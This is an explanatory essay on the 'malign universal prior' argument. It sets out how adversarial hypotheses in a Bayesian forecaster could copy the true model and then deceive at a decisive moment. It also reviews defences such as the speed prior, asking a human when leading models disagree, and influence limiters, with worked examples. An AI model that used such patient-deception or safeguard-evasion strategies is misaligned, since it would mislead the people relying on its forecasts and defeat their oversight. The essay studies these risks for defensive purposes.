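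Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the details of the prior hardly matter. In Matolcsi's example, humanity asks an extremely intelligent and honest forecaster whether its president will be happier in ten years with a decision to fight an alien civilisation or a decision to meet the aliens' demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the forecaster also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated minds may outnumber real ones. If the forecaster is probably in a simulation, whoever runs it can decide what the president will say, and an honest forecast has to allow for their wishes. This is like a corrupt settlement in a prediction market. The forecast may correctly predict what the forecaster will observe but be useless to people who wanted to know about the war.

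This version requires a forecaster that is fairly confident it is in a simulation and can guess what the simulators want, but it doesn't require anyone to compare program lengths. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that any sufficiently powerful system could become such a forecaster if it prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and can reason about what civilisations in other universes would do. Another commenter replied that people would rarely be 95% confident in such an argument, because they would also doubt whether it was the right thing to be thinking about.

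### Forecasts that people can compute

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an answer. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) bases an objection on this. The beings live inside a computer program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to simulate billions of years of history before it outputs anything useful is extremely slow. The beings' influence over the exact prior would then give them very little influence over the forecasts that people actually make.

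Even if an approximation did include the beings' own program, the beings would be simulating a world that was simulating them, and their copy of that world would always run more slowly than the original. By the time the copy reached the crucial forecast, their chance to influence that forecast might have long passed.

One commenter replied that the adversarial hypotheses could reason about the forecaster without fully simulating it. An adviser who competes with nine others for a government's trust can guess what will impress the government without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist objected that approximations nested several layers deep might not stay accurate. The commenter answered that chess programs also plan against opponents who are planning against them, and do well with a crude model of the opponent. Settling this would take a mathematical model, which the discussion did not produce.

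In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant proposed using only programs below a certain length and running time. This mixture is computable in principle, and the usual limit on total loss applies to it. Another participant objected that a program with goals could wait arbitrarily long before making a false prediction. The limit allows this. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 693. Forecasting 0.30 when the true chance is 0.10 adds an expected loss of only 0.12, so the mixture could make almost 6,000 such errors.

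The guarantee therefore can't rule out patient adversaries, though a particular mixture may not contain any. The case for simulated civilisations rests on several guesses about unobservable universes. Adversaries are a much more ordinary risk in a mixture that accepts models from interested parties, because the barrier firm needs only a motive and some skill at forecasting.

### Repairing the prior

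In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor discusses several ways to protect a forecaster from such beings, using the example of a system that predicts what a person will say after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

The most direct fix is to build in the missing fact that the forecaster is a physical computer. But a civilisation could then build many forecasters of the same kind and feed them the same data. Most forecasters with those data would be under its control, so even a correct calculation would give the civilisation's preferred message a high probability. Excluding simulations wouldn't solve this, because the civilisation could use real planets, which Taylor calls "zoos".

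The designers could instead give more weight to forecasts that affect more of the universe. A zoo planet presumably matters less than one where life arose by itself. But they would need a reliable measure of importance before they had a forecaster to help them find it, and an adversary could exploit any mistake in that measure. Taylor was pessimistic about this approach, and reports that Christiano was too.

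Another option is to limit computation. The speed prior, a variant of the Solomonoff prior, penalises programs for running time as well as length, so programs that simulate a universe should be heavily penalised. Taylor still doubts that this would be enough, because a short, fast program might reason about the chance that Earth is a zoo without simulating anything. One commenter asked how such a program could know what the zoo's owners would output unless it simulated them.

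Xu suggests choosing the version of the prior at random, for instance by letting it depend on precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. Adversaries could then no longer tell which forecasts they had a good chance of influencing. The city could similarly keep secret which month's forecast will decide the contract. If the firm's model has 25% of the weight and exaggerates its forecast in one month out of a hundred, there is a 1% chance that this month decides the contract, and the model loses most of its weight if the month is dry. Keeping the month secret fails when the data make it possible to predict that a decision is near, as they would if the council ordered barriers only after heavy rain.

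Kosoy's reply to Taylor accepts that malicious hypotheses may keep some weight and divides the problem into two parts. The designers first have to keep the true hypothesis's weight comparable with that of the malicious ones. Kosoy suggests letting hypotheses refer to the forecaster's source code while adding almost nothing to their length. The true hypothesis could then find the right data by searching for the place where that code is running, instead of including a long description of where a camera is.

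The designers also have to make the system cautious wherever hypotheses with substantial weight disagree. Kosoy describes a program that learns a person's goals by watching what the person does. Malicious hypotheses lose weight each time the program observes them disagreeing with the true one, so attackers would save the disagreements for later dates. The program could respond by giving little importance to those dates and pursuing nearer goals, on which the hypotheses still agree. It would then learn what the person wants in the near future but not what the person ultimately values.

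The second part of this plan depends on the first. Kosoy explains in comments on Xu's post that a system that stops at every small disagreement will never do anything. But if it ignores hypotheses below some minimum weight, it may ignore the true one, because the malicious hypotheses could have astronomically more weight.

### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives an exact rule for caution in a program that learns to choose actions as a particular person would, and can ask the person to choose instead. The program keeps a Bayesian mixture of models of the person. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. The program gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model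 assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the person.

Suppose the city's program imitates its chief engineer, who decides each month whether to hire barriers. Suppose also that the firm has again gained 25% of the weight by copying the true model. In the decisive month, the models make different predictions.

| | Hire barriers | Don't hire |
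|---|---|---|
| True model of the engineer | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Firm's model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lower of the two | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program hires barriers without asking 10% of the time, declines without asking 10% of the time, and asks the engineer the other 80%. In total, the city hires barriers with a probability of 18%, compared with 30% if the program had followed the weighted average. If the engineer would never hire barriers, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, so the program can't choose it without asking, however high a probability the firm's model gives it. The firm's model causes no extra questions until it deviates from the true model, after which each refusal by the engineer divides its odds by nine. With α at 0.0003, four refusals remove it from the leading models.

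This protection works only while the true model remains among the leaders. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of it ever dropping out is at most α divided by its prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.03 and the same α, the chance is at most 1%. They also show that if a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely with the program in charge. When some errors matter much more than others, this guarantee is more useful than a limit on total loss, but it weakens over time and covers only disasters that were already very improbable.

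The program's need for help is also limited. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and the program chooses among A actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12),

where w is the true model's prior weight. The program may therefore keep asking forever, but less and less often. As a practical budget, the bound is useless. For the city it comes to about 60 trillion, and because α has to be smaller than w, it grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

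Their simulation did far better than the bound. The program imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three demanding clients, and it started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the program needed help with roughly 4% of its recommendations. But none of the models was designed to copy the agent and then deviate, so the simulation didn't test the program against a patient adversary.

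Cohen and colleagues suggest that letting the person make many decisions at the start would usually raise the true model's weight and lead to fewer questions later. They note that this doesn't help when most of the models behave almost identically during that period. A patient adversary deliberately behaves like the true model early on. The method also assumes that the true model is in the mixture and that the designers can estimate its prior weight well enough to set α. Under Christiano's argument, malicious programs might outweigh the true one by more than any α the designers would think of choosing could allow for.

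When these conditions hold, asking the expert stops the patient adversary at the decisive moment without discarding anything that honest models contribute. But it takes the expert's time, and it works only if somebody knows the answer. The city can ask an engineer whether she would hire barriers, but not whether a flood will come, because nobody knows that in advance.

### Influence that has to be earned

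For questions that nobody can answer in time, the city can limit how far each source may move the forecast. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes such a method, called the influence limiter, for websites that recommend products from users' ratings. Sources report one after another, and each report moves the running forecast. When the outcome is known, a source gains credit if its report reduced the forecast's error and loses credit if the report increased it. The influence limiter restricts how far a source can move the next forecast, so that the source can lose no more than its accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

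An attacker with n fake identities can therefore do at most c damage in total. As in Kutty and Sami's later design, a source that repeats what others have reported earns nothing. If the firm's model repeated the true hypothesis's reports for ten years, it would reach the decisive month with only its starting allowance.

Suppose the city measures error by logarithmic loss and sets c at 0.1 and n at 1,000. Even if the firm controlled all 1,000 identities, it could push a 10% forecast only to about 19%. Pushing it to 30% would put about 0.25 at risk, so the firm would first have to earn another 0.15 by improving forecasts.

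Honest newcomers face the same restriction, so the city loses some of what they know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest source grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. Preparing for a million fake identities instead of a thousand raises that logarithm from 9.2 to 16.1, so the upper bound on the loss less than doubles. They also prove that no method with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order, because it can't distinguish an informed source from a random guesser until they have long enough records. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, the city can protect itself only by ignoring every source.

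A skilled adversary can still manipulate the forecast if it is patient. If the firm's model reports early and improves the forecast by 0.01 each month, it gains 0.25 in 25 months and can then push the forecast from 10% to 30%. The limiter's guarantee holds, since the firm has done no more damage than good in total, but the council still hires the barriers. Resnick and Sami also warn that their limit covers only the immediate effect of a report, not the way a false report can distort later forecasts. Kutty and Sami's design accounts for attackers who build a reputation in order to misuse it, but its guarantee also concerns the total logarithmic score.

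The city could close this gap by multiplying each month's gains and losses by the money that depends on the forecast. If the decisive month matters 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the push to 30% puts 25 units of credit at risk instead of 0.25. The firm would need 2,500 ordinary months, or more than 200 years, to earn that much credit. But an honest source with the same record would have to wait just as long before it could warn the city of a real flood.
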